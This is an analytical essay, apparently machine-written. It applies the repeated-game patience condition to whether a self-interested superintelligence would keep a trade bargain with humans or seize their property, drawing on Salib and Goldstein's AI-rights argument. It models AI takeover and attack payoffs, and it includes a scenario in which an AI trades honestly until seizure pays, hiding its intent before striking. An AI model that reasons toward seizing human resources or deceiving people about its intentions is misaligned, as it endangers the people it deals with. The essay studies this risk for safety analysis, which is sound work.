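# The grim-trigger patience condition for a superintelligence dealing with humans

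## The repeated game and the patience condition

The grim-trigger patience condition is a result in the theory of repeated games. It gives the least weight a self-interested player can put on the future and still do better by keeping a bargain than by breaking it, when the only penalty for breaking it is that the other side never cooperates again. Game theorists usually apply it to people or competing firms. Here the player is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, and the other side is humanity.

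Suppose that such an AI has promised to leave humans their homes, land and factories, and that every year it pays humans for goods and services. Nobody can force it to keep its promise. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that courts would be no help with a promise on this scale, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". Suppose also that the AI cares only about its own payoff, so it will break the promise if doing so gives it a higher payoff. Whether humans keep their property then depends on what the AI would gain by taking it, what it would lose when trade stopped, and how much it cares about later years compared with this one.

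### A single round

The usual model of a temptation like this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other is about to do. For the AI, cooperating means leaving human property alone and paying its bills. For humans, it means going on trading. Four payoffs describe the AI's position:

- The temptation payoff, T, is what it gets in the period in which it breaks the bargain while humans keep it.
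- The reward payoff, R, is what it gets in each period in which both sides keep the bargain.
- The punishment payoff, P, is what it gets in each period after cooperation has ended.
- The sucker payoff, S, is what it gets in a period in which it keeps the bargain and humans cheat.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) uses this definition in its survey of laboratory experiments.

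Salib and Goldstein model a single confrontation between humans and AIs as a game with the same payoffs for both sides. If humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have got 3,000 each by both holding back. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

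That model covers AIs of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but run a real risk in an all-out conflict. They set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because such systems might neither need nor fear humans. They add that even a superintelligence need not belong in that group, since human labor could stay worth buying long after AIs surpass it. An AI that still gains a little from trade but could take a great deal is near the limit of what their model covers, and in that case the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order.

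### What repetition changes

A trading relationship is a long series of choices, and each side can base its current choice on what the other did before. *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979) distinguishes a strategy in a single game, which is one play, from a strategy in a repeated game, which is a sequence of rules, one for each round, that can refer to earlier outcomes. "Trade with the AI as long as it has never taken anything" is a repeated-game strategy.

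But repetition alone isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both sides know the relationship will end after ten years. In year ten the AI has no future trade to lose, so it takes the property, and humans, who can see this coming, have no reason to cooperate that year either. Both sides therefore know in year nine that cooperating won't change what happens in year ten, so they defect in year nine too. The same reasoning applies to year eight, and so on back to the start. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, sets out this argument and notes that it holds for any finite number of rounds.

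An open end prevents this unraveling. If the relationship might stop after any round, but no round is known in advance to be the last, there is always some future trade left to lose. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight rounds with one that lasts eight rounds on average. After seven rounds, the first has become a one-shot game, while the second, if it is still going, will last another eight rounds on average. So it makes a large difference whether an AI knows when it will stop needing humans or only thinks it may at some point. If both sides know the date, the bargain unravels backwards from it, however patient they are.

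### Deriving the threshold

Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects once, then never cooperating again. Suppose that humans follow this strategy, trading with the AI every period until it breaks its promise and never again from the next period on. Whether they would really do this is a separate question. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that the AI gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two periods away gets a weight of δ², and so on.

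An AI that keeps the bargain forever gets R in every period. The discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An AI that breaks the bargain now gets T once. After that humans have stopped cooperating for good, and the best it can do is to collect P in every later period, for a total of

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the bargain is at least as good as breaking it when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

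Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ), which is positive, gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Moving the terms in δ to the left and the rest to the right gives

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R,

and dividing by T − P gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the patience threshold, δ*. The numerator is the AI's gain in the period when it breaks its word. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the AI loses in every later period.

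If payoffs stay the same from year to year, the comparison needs to cover only two plans, keeping the bargain forever and breaking it at once. A plan to behave well for twenty years and strike in the twenty-first can't beat the better of these. The value of keeping the bargain for n periods and then breaking it is a weighted average of the value of keeping it forever and the value of breaking it at once, with weights 1 − δⁿ and δⁿ. An average of two numbers never exceeds the larger, so if a delayed breach beats keeping the bargain forever, an immediate breach is better still. An AI that expected the gain from a breach to grow could have good reason to wait.

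The condition has a second form, which is often easier to think with. Write r for the discount rate per period, so that δ = 1/(1 + r). Then the condition becomes

T − R ≤ (R − P)/r.

The left side is a one-time gain. The right side is the present value of losing R − P every period, starting with the next. It is calculated the same way as the value of a bond that pays 3 a year forever, which is worth 60 to someone who discounts at 5 percent.

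With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that threshold, keeping the bargain is worth 3/0.5 = 6, and breaking it is also worth 5 + 1 = 6. For a more patient AI with δ = 0.6, keeping the bargain is worth 7.5 and breaking it is worth 6.5, so the AI keeps it. At δ = 0.4, keeping the bargain is worth 5 and breaking it is worth about 5.7, so the AI breaks it.

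The threshold can be much lower than this. In Rasmusen's example, cheating yields 8, mutual cooperation 7 and mutual defection 0. A cheater gains 1 once and loses 7 in every later period, so δ* is 0.125, and cooperation holds at any discount rate up to 700 percent per period.

Humans have their own patience condition, with different values of T, R and P, but they meet it easily in this case because they could gain little by cheating a superintelligence and stand to lose both the trade and their property.

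### What the formula takes for granted

The threshold makes sense only if T is above R and R is above P. If T is no higher than R, the AI gains nothing from a breach even in the short run, and it keeps the bargain at any discount factor. If R equals P, the AI loses nothing when trade ends, so the threshold is exactly 1 and no discount factor below 1 is high enough. If R is below P and T is above both, the threshold is above 1.

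Using the formula without checking the order of the payoffs can give a wrong answer. Take T = 2, R = 1 and P = 3, so that the AI is better off after the relationship ends than at any time during it. The formula gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 3) = −1, a threshold that any AI would seem to meet. In fact, every AI would break this bargain, because it would get 2 now and 3 in every later period instead of 1 in every period. The error comes from the last step of the derivation, where dividing by a negative T − P should have reversed the inequality. This case is plausible for an AI that could take productive property, because anything the property later yielded would count towards P.

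The sucker payoff, S, doesn't appear in the formula. As Rasmusen notes, a player deciding whether to break a cooperative arrangement can't end up with S by breaking it, so the size of S doesn't affect the decision.

The threshold doesn't depend on the units or zero point of the payoffs. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding the same amount to all three leaves both differences unchanged. Salib and Goldstein's 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000 therefore give the same 0.5 as 5, 3 and 1. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* uses payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 for the same game, which also give 0.5, since they are 5, 3 and 1 halved, plus 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette use this freedom to set P at 0 and R at 1 in every experiment they compare. The threshold then depends only on g, the extra gain from defecting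 measured in units of R − P, and equals g/(1 + g).

The possibility of adding a constant has a practical consequence for a superintelligence. Such an AI might earn enormous sums from activities that have nothing to do with humans. If it would earn them whether it kept the bargain, broke it or had already broken it, they enter T, R and P equally and leave the threshold where it was. Being rich doesn't in itself make the AI more or less trustworthy. One can set its income without humans to zero and count only the differences. (This holds for payoffs as the AI values them. If each further unit of resources were worth less to it than the last, its other wealth would change how much it valued both the trade and the property, though not necessarily by the same proportion.)

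What does move the threshold is the ratio between the differences, and in this respect the repeated game is unlike the single round. Salib and Goldstein write that their exact numbers don't matter, only how they rank, and for one round that is right. To test a different point they lower the temptation payoff from 5,000 to 3,999 and leave the rest alone. The single round is still a prisoner's dilemma and both sides still attack. If the same payoffs came round every period, however, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 999/2,999, or about 0.33. (This is a use of the numbers that they don't make, since an attack in their model is meant to finish the other side off.)

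### An equilibrium, but not a forecast

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the usual source for the idea behind the patience condition, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod later named the grim strategy after Friedman. A supergame is an infinite sequence of ordinary games. The main example in the paper's opening pages is an oligopoly, in which a few firms know they will face the same competitors repeatedly. Friedman argued that the usual notion of a "threat" makes no sense in such a setting and proposed looking at "temptation" instead.

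Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate Friedman's theorem. If players discount the future little enough, they can indefinitely sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game by returning permanently to that equilibrium after any deviation. This punishment is itself an equilibrium because, once each side expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by being the only one to stop defecting. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium, but that his strategies also meet the stricter standard of subgame perfection, under which the players' plans must remain best replies after every possible history, including one that contains a breach.

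Friedman's theorem is one of the folk theorems, so called because the original was widely known among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. In the original, players with enough patience can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The proof uses the same idea as the patience condition, that a momentary gain is small next to a punishment that lasts forever. But the theorem gives no threshold for "enough" patience, and that threshold is what matters for an AI with a large temptation. In a prisoner's dilemma from Fudenberg and Maskin, the possible equilibria change abruptly at a discount factor of one half. Below one half, the only equilibrium has both players defecting in every period. At one half, cooperation under grim trigger becomes an equilibrium, along with many other patterns of play.

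Defection by both players in every round is still an equilibrium at any discount factor, since a player who cooperated with a permanent defector would get S instead of P and change nothing later on. Rasmusen adds that with patient enough players, any pattern of behavior over any finite stretch of rounds can belong to some equilibrium, so someone who favors one equilibrium has to explain why the players would end up in it. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from laboratory evidence that most players don't necessarily cooperate just because cooperation is an equilibrium. Clearing the threshold therefore gives an AI sufficient reason to keep its word if it expects humans to trade for as long as it does so, but not if it expects them to cheat or withdraw anyway.

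The condition is firmer as a necessary condition than as a sufficient one. Permanent defection is the strongest punishment available within the game, as Dal Bó and Fréchette note, and any milder punishment requires more patience. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, suppose humans stopped trading for two periods after a breach and then forgave it. The AI would gain 2 at once and lose 2 in each of the next two periods, so it would keep its word only if δ + δ² were at least 1. That requires a δ of about 0.62, compared with 0.5 under grim trigger. If humans forgave after one period, no δ below 1 would be enough. So if the AI's δ is below the grim-trigger threshold, and the worst humans can do is leave it with P, no rule for withdrawing and resuming trade will give it a reason to keep accepting R every period.

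### What the discount factor contains

The discount factor δ depends only partly on a player's temperament. Rasmusen combines pure time preference, which is how much a player would rather have something now than later, with the probability that the game stops before the next round. His δ is the probability that the next round takes place, divided by one plus the rate of time preference per round. With a time preference of 2 percent and a 3 percent chance of ending, δ is 0.97/1.02, or about 0.951. Conitzer at one point interprets the discount factor purely as the probability that the game continues.

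The length of a round is the third ingredient, and the continuous version of the formula makes it explicit:

δ = e^(−(ρ + h)Δ).

In this expression, ρ is the yearly rate of pure time preference, h is the yearly hazard of the relationship ending, and Δ is the length of a period in years. The factor e^(−ρΔ) is the weight the AI gives to a payoff that is certain to come one period later, and e^(−hΔ) is the chance that the relationship lasts that long. The discount factor δ is the product of the two. With ρ = 0.02, h = 0.03 and periods of a year, δ is again about 0.951.

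The hazard h covers anything that might end the relationship even if the AI behaved perfectly. A catastrophe might destroy one side, or the AI might build machines that do what it had been buying from people. The formula adds time preference and hazard together, so a one-point rise in either weakens the bargain by the same amount. Both can vary over time, in which case Rasmusen suggests using their highest values, because a bargain that survives those will survive lower ones. But if the chance of the relationship ending rises towards certainty over time, as human mortality does, the folk theorem no longer applies, even if the chance never reaches certainty. This may be the case for an AI that finds humans slightly more dispensable every year.

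A discount factor means little without the length of a period. If periods are yearly, a factor of 0.5 means that a payoff loses half its value with each year of delay. If they are daily, an agent with the same factor barely cares about next week and gives a payoff a year away a weight of less than 10^-100. The table converts three per-period factors into yearly discount rates.

| Discount factor per period | Yearly rate if a period is a year | Yearly rate if a period is a day |
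|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | about 3,800% |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 44% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 3.7% |

The effect of dealing with the AI daily instead of yearly depends on the kind of breach, so the table doesn't show that humans could make almost any bargain safe this way. A "period" is the time between a breach and the human response to it. Suppose first that the AI cheats gradually, for example by delivering less than it promised, and gains an extra 10 a year until humans react, while honest trade is worth 1 a year to it. If humans react after a year, T − R is 10 and R − P is 1, so δ* is 10/11, or 0.909 per year. If they react after a day, both amounts are 365 times smaller, so δ* is still 0.909, but now per day. An AI would fail that test only if it discounted the future by more than 10 percent a day.

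Now suppose the breach is a single seizure worth 10, all collected at once, so that a quick reaction no longer reduces the gain. With daily periods, T − R is still 10 but R − P is only 1/365, so δ* rises from 0.909 to about 0.9997. The two thresholds require nearly the same patience, because the first applies to a year and the second to a day. The AI keeps its word if ρ + h is below about 9.5 percent a year with yearly periods, or about 10 percent a year with daily ones. Comparing yearly rates is therefore safer than comparing values of δ from periods of different lengths. Taking people's property is much closer to the seizure than to the trickle, so frequent dealing barely relaxes the patience condition for it.

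The derivation assumes a discount factor. It doesn't establish what ρ would be for a superintelligence, or whether it would have any time preference at all. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) also assumes discount factors, in a model where AI agents play an infinitely repeated game and each has a private discount factor between 0 and 1. If a superintelligence's discount factor were also private, humans would have to infer from its conduct whether it met the patience condition. But an impatient AI that hadn't yet had anything worth seizing might have behaved just like a patient one.

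Kang also separates how much an agent values the future from whether it plans for it. An agent that predicts only the other side's next move and picks its best reply one round at a time in effect plays as if δ were zero, so it shouldn't be expected to sustain cooperation that depends on later payoffs. A superintelligence would presumably plan much further ahead, so its δ would depend on ρ and h. Even if ρ were zero, meaning the AI had no preference for sooner over later, a 2 percent yearly chance that the relationship would end for other reasons would limit δ to 0.980 a year, which is below a yearly threshold of 0.99.

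## How small trade and large seizable assets move the threshold

Two quantities determine all three payoffs in the patience condition for an AI dealing with humans. The trade gain, g, is what dealing with humans adds to the AI's payoff each year. The seizure value, A, is the one-off net value to the AI of what it could take from them. As before, one can set the AI's no-trade income, meaning what it earns without humans or their assets, to zero.

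Suppose that the AI uses up what it seizes once, as it would a stockpile of fuel. (Factories and land that go on producing after the seizure are a harder case.) While it keeps the bargain, it gets R = g a year. In the year it breaks the bargain humans are still trading, so it gets that year's trade as well as the assets, and T = g + A. After that it has neither trade nor assets, so P = 0. This makes T − R equal to A and T − P equal to A + g, and the threshold becomes

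δ* = A/(A + g).

Stated as a discount rate, the condition is

r ≤ g/A.

The AI keeps the bargain only if its yearly discount rate is no higher than its yearly gain from trade divided by the value of what it could seize. If trade is worth 1 a year and the seizable assets are worth 50, the highest rate at which the bargain holds is 2 percent.

An AI that could take the assets this year could also take them next year. By waiting, it loses a year's discount on the assets, rA, and gains another year of trade, worth g. If g is at least rA, waiting is at least as good as taking the assets now, and the AI faces the same choice a year later. So an AI that could rob humans at any time might put it off forever.

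The table gives the threshold for five ratios of seizure value to yearly trade gain.

| A/g | Patience threshold δ* | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.0001% |

Discount factors understate the differences between the hard cases. When the ratio rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, δ* rises by less than 0.0001, but the highest allowable rate falls by a factor of 100.

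The ratio A/g is also the number of years of trade needed to equal the value of the assets. Suppose the AI has no time preference and discounts later years only because the relationship might end for some other reason. It then keeps the bargain only if it expects, on average, at least A/g more years of trade, which is a century for a ratio of 100 and ten thousand years for a ratio of 10,000. If the relationship has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, δ is at most 0.98, and the AI keeps the bargain only if the ratio is 49 or less.

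### Only the ratio counts

Since g and A enter the condition only as a ratio, halving the trade gain has the same effect as doubling the seizure value. If trade is worth 1 a year and the assets are worth 100, the highest allowable rate is 1 percent. Reducing the trade gain to 0.5 or increasing the assets to 200 lowers that rate to 0.5 percent, and δ* is 0.995 in either case. An AI that learned to make for itself half of what it had been buying from people would therefore be as tempted to seize their assets as if those assets had doubled in value.

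The threshold also doesn't depend on how small humanity is relative to the AI's total wealth. Suppose the AI earns 1,000,000 a year without humans, trade with them adds 1, and their assets are worth 50. Then R is 1,000,001, T is 1,000,051 and P is 1,000,000. The threshold is 50/51, or about 0.980, the same as if the AI earned nothing on its own.

The threshold depends on the value of trade with humans relative to the value of the property a superintelligence could seize from them. If both amounts were a thousand times smaller, the threshold would stay the same. So even if both are trivial to a superintelligence, that alone doesn't show that it would leave humans alone or that it would have no reason to keep a bargain with them.

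Offering the AI more trade therefore doesn't always make humans safer. A society that provides 1 a year in trade and owns assets worth 20 can rely on any AI with a discount rate of up to 5 percent. A society that provides 100 a year and owns assets worth 10,000 can rely only on an AI with a rate of up to 1 percent, even though its trade is worth a hundred times as much.

The seizure value A is a net figure, so it depends on the AI's power as well as on how much humans own. Salib and Goldstein describe a hypothetical war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning, so each side can expect to end up with 40 percent of the original total. If the AI held half of all resources before the war, it would lose 10 percent of the total on average by fighting. A would then be negative, and the AI would keep the peace however impatient it was.

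Even if the amount of human property stays the same, the threshold depends on the AI's odds of victory and how much the war would destroy. With a 62.5 percent chance of victory, the AI would expect to end the war with the half it started with, so A would be zero. An AI certain to win would finish with 80 percent, making A 30 percent of the total. If it could also win without destroying anything, A would be 50 percent. With a trade gain of 0.5 percent of the total each year, the highest allowable discount rate would be about 1.7 percent for the AI certain to win a destructive war and 1 percent for the one that could win without damage.

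### Trade worth 3 a round against an attack worth 5,000

Salib and Goldstein's main argument for peace rests on the same comparison between a small repeated gain and a large single one. They begin with an ordinary sale, which is a prisoner's dilemma when nobody can enforce it. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If one performs and the other cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If neither performs, each gets 1.

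An enforceable contract changes those payoffs. The victim can sue, a court makes the cheat pay what the contract was worth, and litigation uses up some of the value. Each side then gets 2 after a breach, so cheating no longer beats the 3 from an honest sale. This is why Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. A court could enforce the sale of a vaccine or computing time, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity.

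A single sale still gives an AI very little reason not to attack. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the sale earns each side 3, while attacking a side that doesn't attack back yields 5,000. They respond that the two sides can trade repeatedly but attack only once. In each round, humans and the AI choose between trading and attacking, and an attack by either ends play. Salib told Filan (2025), in *44*, a podcast episode about the article, that the two sides could make this choice every day. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned each side 5,001, more than an attack would have.

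In the notation used here, g is 3 and T is 5,000. A is 4,997, because an AI that attacks misses that round's trade, so the ratio A/g is about 1,666. This ratio doesn't prevent cooperation by an AI that doesn't discount at all, since the gains from endless trade have no upper limit.

### Adding a discount factor

For an AI that does discount future rounds, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ), counting the present round. This is at least 5,000 only if δ is at least 1 − 3/5,000, or 0.9994, which means a discount rate of at most about 0.06 percent per round.

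How demanding the 0.06 percent limit is depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is a day, as in Salib's description, the limit compounds to about 24 percent a year. An AI with a time preference of 5 percent a year and a 5 percent yearly chance of losing its trading partner would easily meet it. If a round is a year, the limit is only 0.06 percent a year, and even an AI with no time preference would fail if the relationship had a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year.

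The difference arises because the payoff is 3 per round, however long a round lasts. With daily rounds, trade brings in 1,095 a year, so an attack is worth about four and a half years of trade, compared with nearly 1,700 years if rounds are yearly. Splitting the same year's trade into 365 smaller deals wouldn't have this effect, because the yearly gain would still be 3.

An attack may also add less than 5,000. In Salib and Goldstein's single confrontation, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and use their own resources. Their version with repeated trade drops that option, so peaceful players receive only the proceeds of trade. If an AI that keeps the peace has its 3,000 as well, an attack adds only 2,000, and the total gains from trade exceed that after 667 rounds. The threshold falls to 0.9985, which allows a yearly discount rate of up to about 73 percent with daily rounds and 0.15 percent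 with yearly ones.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore discounting, and write that adding it would, in general, "simply mean more iterations were required for cooperation to dominate". That is right if the AI is patient enough, but if its patience is below the threshold, no number of rounds will make cooperation dominate. The table shows both cases, using their original payoffs of 3 and 5,000.

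| Discount factor per round | Value of endless trade | Rounds until trade is worth more than 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.99 | 300 | never |

At a discount factor of 0.999, the first 1,667 rounds of trade are worth about 2,434 in present terms, and all later rounds together add less than 600. The total is below the 5,000 an attack is worth, so an AI this impatient attacks even if it expects humans to trade honestly forever. At exactly 0.9994, endless trade is worth the same as an attack and the AI is indifferent, but any finite number of rounds is worth less than 5,000. Discounting can therefore delay the point at which trade overtakes attack or prevent trade from ever overtaking it.

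The same correction applies to Salib and Goldstein's remark that the total value of trade can become "astronomical" if the players continue long enough. This is true of the undiscounted total, but if payoffs stay the same, the trade is never worth more than 3/(1 − δ) to an AI that discounts at a constant rate.

If A/g is 10,000 and both the trade gain and the seizure value grow by 1 percent a year, the highest allowable discount rate rises from 0.01 percent to about 1.01 percent. The ratio stays the same, but the AI can seize more the longer it waits. Growth in human assets alone would be much less reassuring, because it could give the AI a reason to wait only so that it could seize more later.

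### What the formal appendix assumes

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with a formal example in an appendix. It has three rounds, and in each of them humans and the AI can cooperate, cheat on that round's contract or end the game for good. They use small payoffs so that three rounds are enough for cooperation to win:

- A player who ends the game gets 10 if the other side doesn't end it too, and the other side gets 0. If both end it, each gets 2.
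- If both cooperate in a round, each adds 4 to its payoff. If both cheat, each adds 1.
- If only one cheats, the one who cooperates gets 3 and the cheat gets 2. (The summary table for the first round has the 3 and the 2 the other way round, but cooperating is better than cheating either way.)

The example's solution, worked backwards from the last round, has both sides cooperating throughout and finishing with 12 each. A payoff in the third round counts as much as one in the first, so the discount factor δ is 1. The example therefore can't support the footnote's claim about discounting.

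It is also surprising that cooperation survives in a game with a known last round, where an AI has no later trade to lose. It survives because Salib and Goldstein treat the payoff of 10 for ending the game as the player's total for the whole game, replacing everything it earned earlier. An AI that has earned 8 in two rounds and ends the game in the third therefore finishes with 10 rather than 18. Ending the game at that point gains it only 2, while cooperating gains it 4. Their table for the first round confirms this way of counting. If both sides cheat in that round and then end the game, each finishes with 2, whereas adding the 1 from cheating would give 3.

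If the AI kept its earlier gains, the three-round example would have the opposite result, and both sides would end the game immediately. In the last round, ending the game would add 10 and cooperating would add 4, so both the AI and humans would end it, and each would expect only 2 from that round. In the second round, cooperating would then be worth 4 + 2 = 6, still less than the 10 from ending the game, and the same would hold in the first round.

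In reality, if an AI had already spent its earnings on its own goals, attacking later wouldn't undo what it had achieved. But the case for trade doesn't require the AI to lose past gains if the relationship has no known last round, as in Salib and Goldstein's main model. The threshold of 0.9994 assumes that an attack forfeits only future trade, so it is the same in round 10,000 as in round one. An AI that has kept its earlier gains therefore faces the same choice in round 1,667 as it did at the start.

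The example also leaves open how the two sides would come to cooperate, because both ending the game in the first round is another equilibrium. If we ignore cheating, an AI that cooperates in that round finishes with 12 if humans cooperate and 0 if they end the game. If the AI ends the game, it gets 10 if humans cooperate and 2 if they end it too. Cooperating is better only if the AI thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to cooperate.

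Salib and Goldstein use risk dominance to choose the cooperative equilibrium. With two actions and the same payoffs for both sides, risk dominance selects the action that does better when the other side is equally likely to take either. At even odds, cooperating and ending the game are both worth 6, so they tie. Mutual cooperation still gives both sides a higher payoff.

In the larger game, where both sides get 1,000 if both attack, doubt about whether humans will trade raises the threshold. An AI that thought humans were as likely to attack as to trade would expect 3,000 from attacking. Trading would give it an expected half of the value of endless trade, since it gets nothing if it trades while humans attack. Endless trade would therefore have to be worth 6,000, which requires a δ of 0.9995. The discount factor changes little, but the highest allowable discount rate falls from 0.06 to 0.05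 percent per round.

### From moderate power to superintelligence

The AIs of moderate power that Salib and Goldstein address have this fear of attack, but AIs that could reliably overpower humanity would not. Filan suggested to Salib that a side sure of winning would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib agreed. He added that the losses from winning could still exceed the gains, and that the value of keeping humans around also mattered.

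The article makes a similar point about AIs that grow stronger. Their choice depends on whether defeating humans would be worth more to them than continuing to trade, and the odds of winning are only one part of that. The formula can therefore cover a superintelligence that is certain to win. Such an AI has a large A, because it risks nothing and destroys little, but it can still have a positive g. If humans can sell it something that saves it time or resources for better uses, the bargain holds at a low enough discount rate.

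Salib and Goldstein describe the limiting case as an AI that could attack with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. In the formula, g is then zero and δ* is 1, so the bargain fails for any AI that discounts the future at all. They argue that an AI would have no reason to cooperate only if it were extremely powerful, with no losses to fear in a conflict, no limits on how much it could do at once, or both.

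The more heavily an AI discounts the future, the lower the ratio of A to g at which it breaks the bargain. If it discounts at 1 percent a year, it robs humans at any ratio above 100, even though it would still profit from every later year of trade. If it discounts at 0.1 percent, it can keep the bargain at ratios up to 1,000.

The ratio could also rise during the relationship. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that uses its earnings from trade to become more powerful, until it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Suppose such an AI discounts at 1 percent a year and could seize assets worth 100 at any time, while the trade gain falls slowly from 3 a year towards zero. Delaying the seizure by a year loses it about 1. It therefore keeps the bargain until the next year's trade would be worth less than 1 and then seizes the assets, so humans would see only honest trade before the seizure.

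## What trade with humans would be worth to a superintelligence

The usual reason for expecting an AI to keep gaining from trade is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The gains depend on opportunity cost, which is what each party gives up to make something. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far better at both. But with the energy for one video, the AI could have made four hamburgers, while the person could have made only one.

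Suppose the person makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person uses 10,000 joules to make the video instead of 20,000 to make the hamburgers. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make its own video, so it saves 10 joules. Any price between one and four hamburgers would leave both sides better off. Below one, the person would do better to make hamburgers, and above four, the AI would do better to make the video.

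### A gain with a ceiling but no floor

Such a price exists whenever the two sides' opportunity costs differ, but the principle doesn't determine how much the AI gains. At a price of one hamburger, the AI saves 15 joules per video, and at four it saves nothing. Even if the person worked for free, the AI would save only the 20 joules it would use to make the video itself. In general, the trade gain, g, can't exceed the resources the AI would use to do the humans' work itself.

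Now suppose the AI becomes a hundred times more efficient at both tasks, so that a hamburger takes 0.05 joules and a video 0.2. The opportunity costs haven't changed, so the two sides can still trade a video for two hamburgers. But the AI now saves only 0.1 joules on each video instead of 10. If it became a million times more efficient, it would still have a comparative advantage in hamburgers, but it would gain almost nothing from the trade.

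Relative to the fuel the AI could seize from humans, g has fallen a hundredfold, whether measured in joules or hamburgers. Each joule now does a hundred times as much, so the joules saved still make two hamburgers, but the seized fuel would also make a hundred times as many hamburgers as before.

### The value of an AI's time

Salib and Goldstein give several reasons why human work might stay valuable for longer than people expect. Training data for some tasks may be hard to get, and robots may be worse than human hands at delicate work. AIs still fail at things they seem well equipped to do, which makes it hard to predict what they will master and when. More speculatively, AIs trained on human writing might prefer that humans do certain jobs. But Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become more efficient than people at every task that AIs value, and from then on their case for trade depends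 on opportunity cost.

Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer named Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost billing. Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but that would take computing power it could use to find primes. So it hires people to do the maintenance and gives them in return something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

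An AI can copy itself, so its time isn't scarce in the way Alice's is. Its work is more likely to be limited by chips or energy, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on which. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips can gain by hiring them. They do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do the work itself. (Leaving scarce energy to humans would also have a cost of its own.)

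Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a similar argument about a superintelligence that wants zinc. It might be better than people at producing zinc, but its processing power could be more useful for interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. It would then gain more by leaving zinc production to humans.

If Alice's rate rose to $10,000 an hour, hiring the accountant would save her $4,700 instead of $200. An AI's savings from trade would also be worth more if its computing time became more valuable, but so would anything it could seize and use for computing. These arguments therefore don't show that g will grow without limit as AIs improve. Suppose a person's work saves the AI 100 hours on a chip. Finding primes ten times faster makes those hours worth ten times as much, but it does the same for every chip that humans own. The person still saves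 the AI only 100 hours, or fewer if it also gets better at maintaining servers.

Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs legal rights would do nothing for human safety once humans had nothing to offer. Trade in resources could postpone that point, because an AI might value some resources more than their owners do. But once the AI had bought those resources, only labor would be left to trade.

### Who receives the gain

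In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what human labor would be worth in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with computers. He assumes that computing power, or compute, grows without limit. In the long run, no wage exceeds the value of the compute needed to reproduce the worker's most compute-intensive task. Labor's share of national income falls towards zero, but wages don't. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI.

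Human labor could be worth a great deal at first. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22. If reproducing a person's work took as much computing as the brain does, all of that capacity could replace only ten thousand to a million people. In the very long run, however, Restrepo allows for a capacity of 10^54, and the brains of eight billion people would match less than one part in 10^26 of it.

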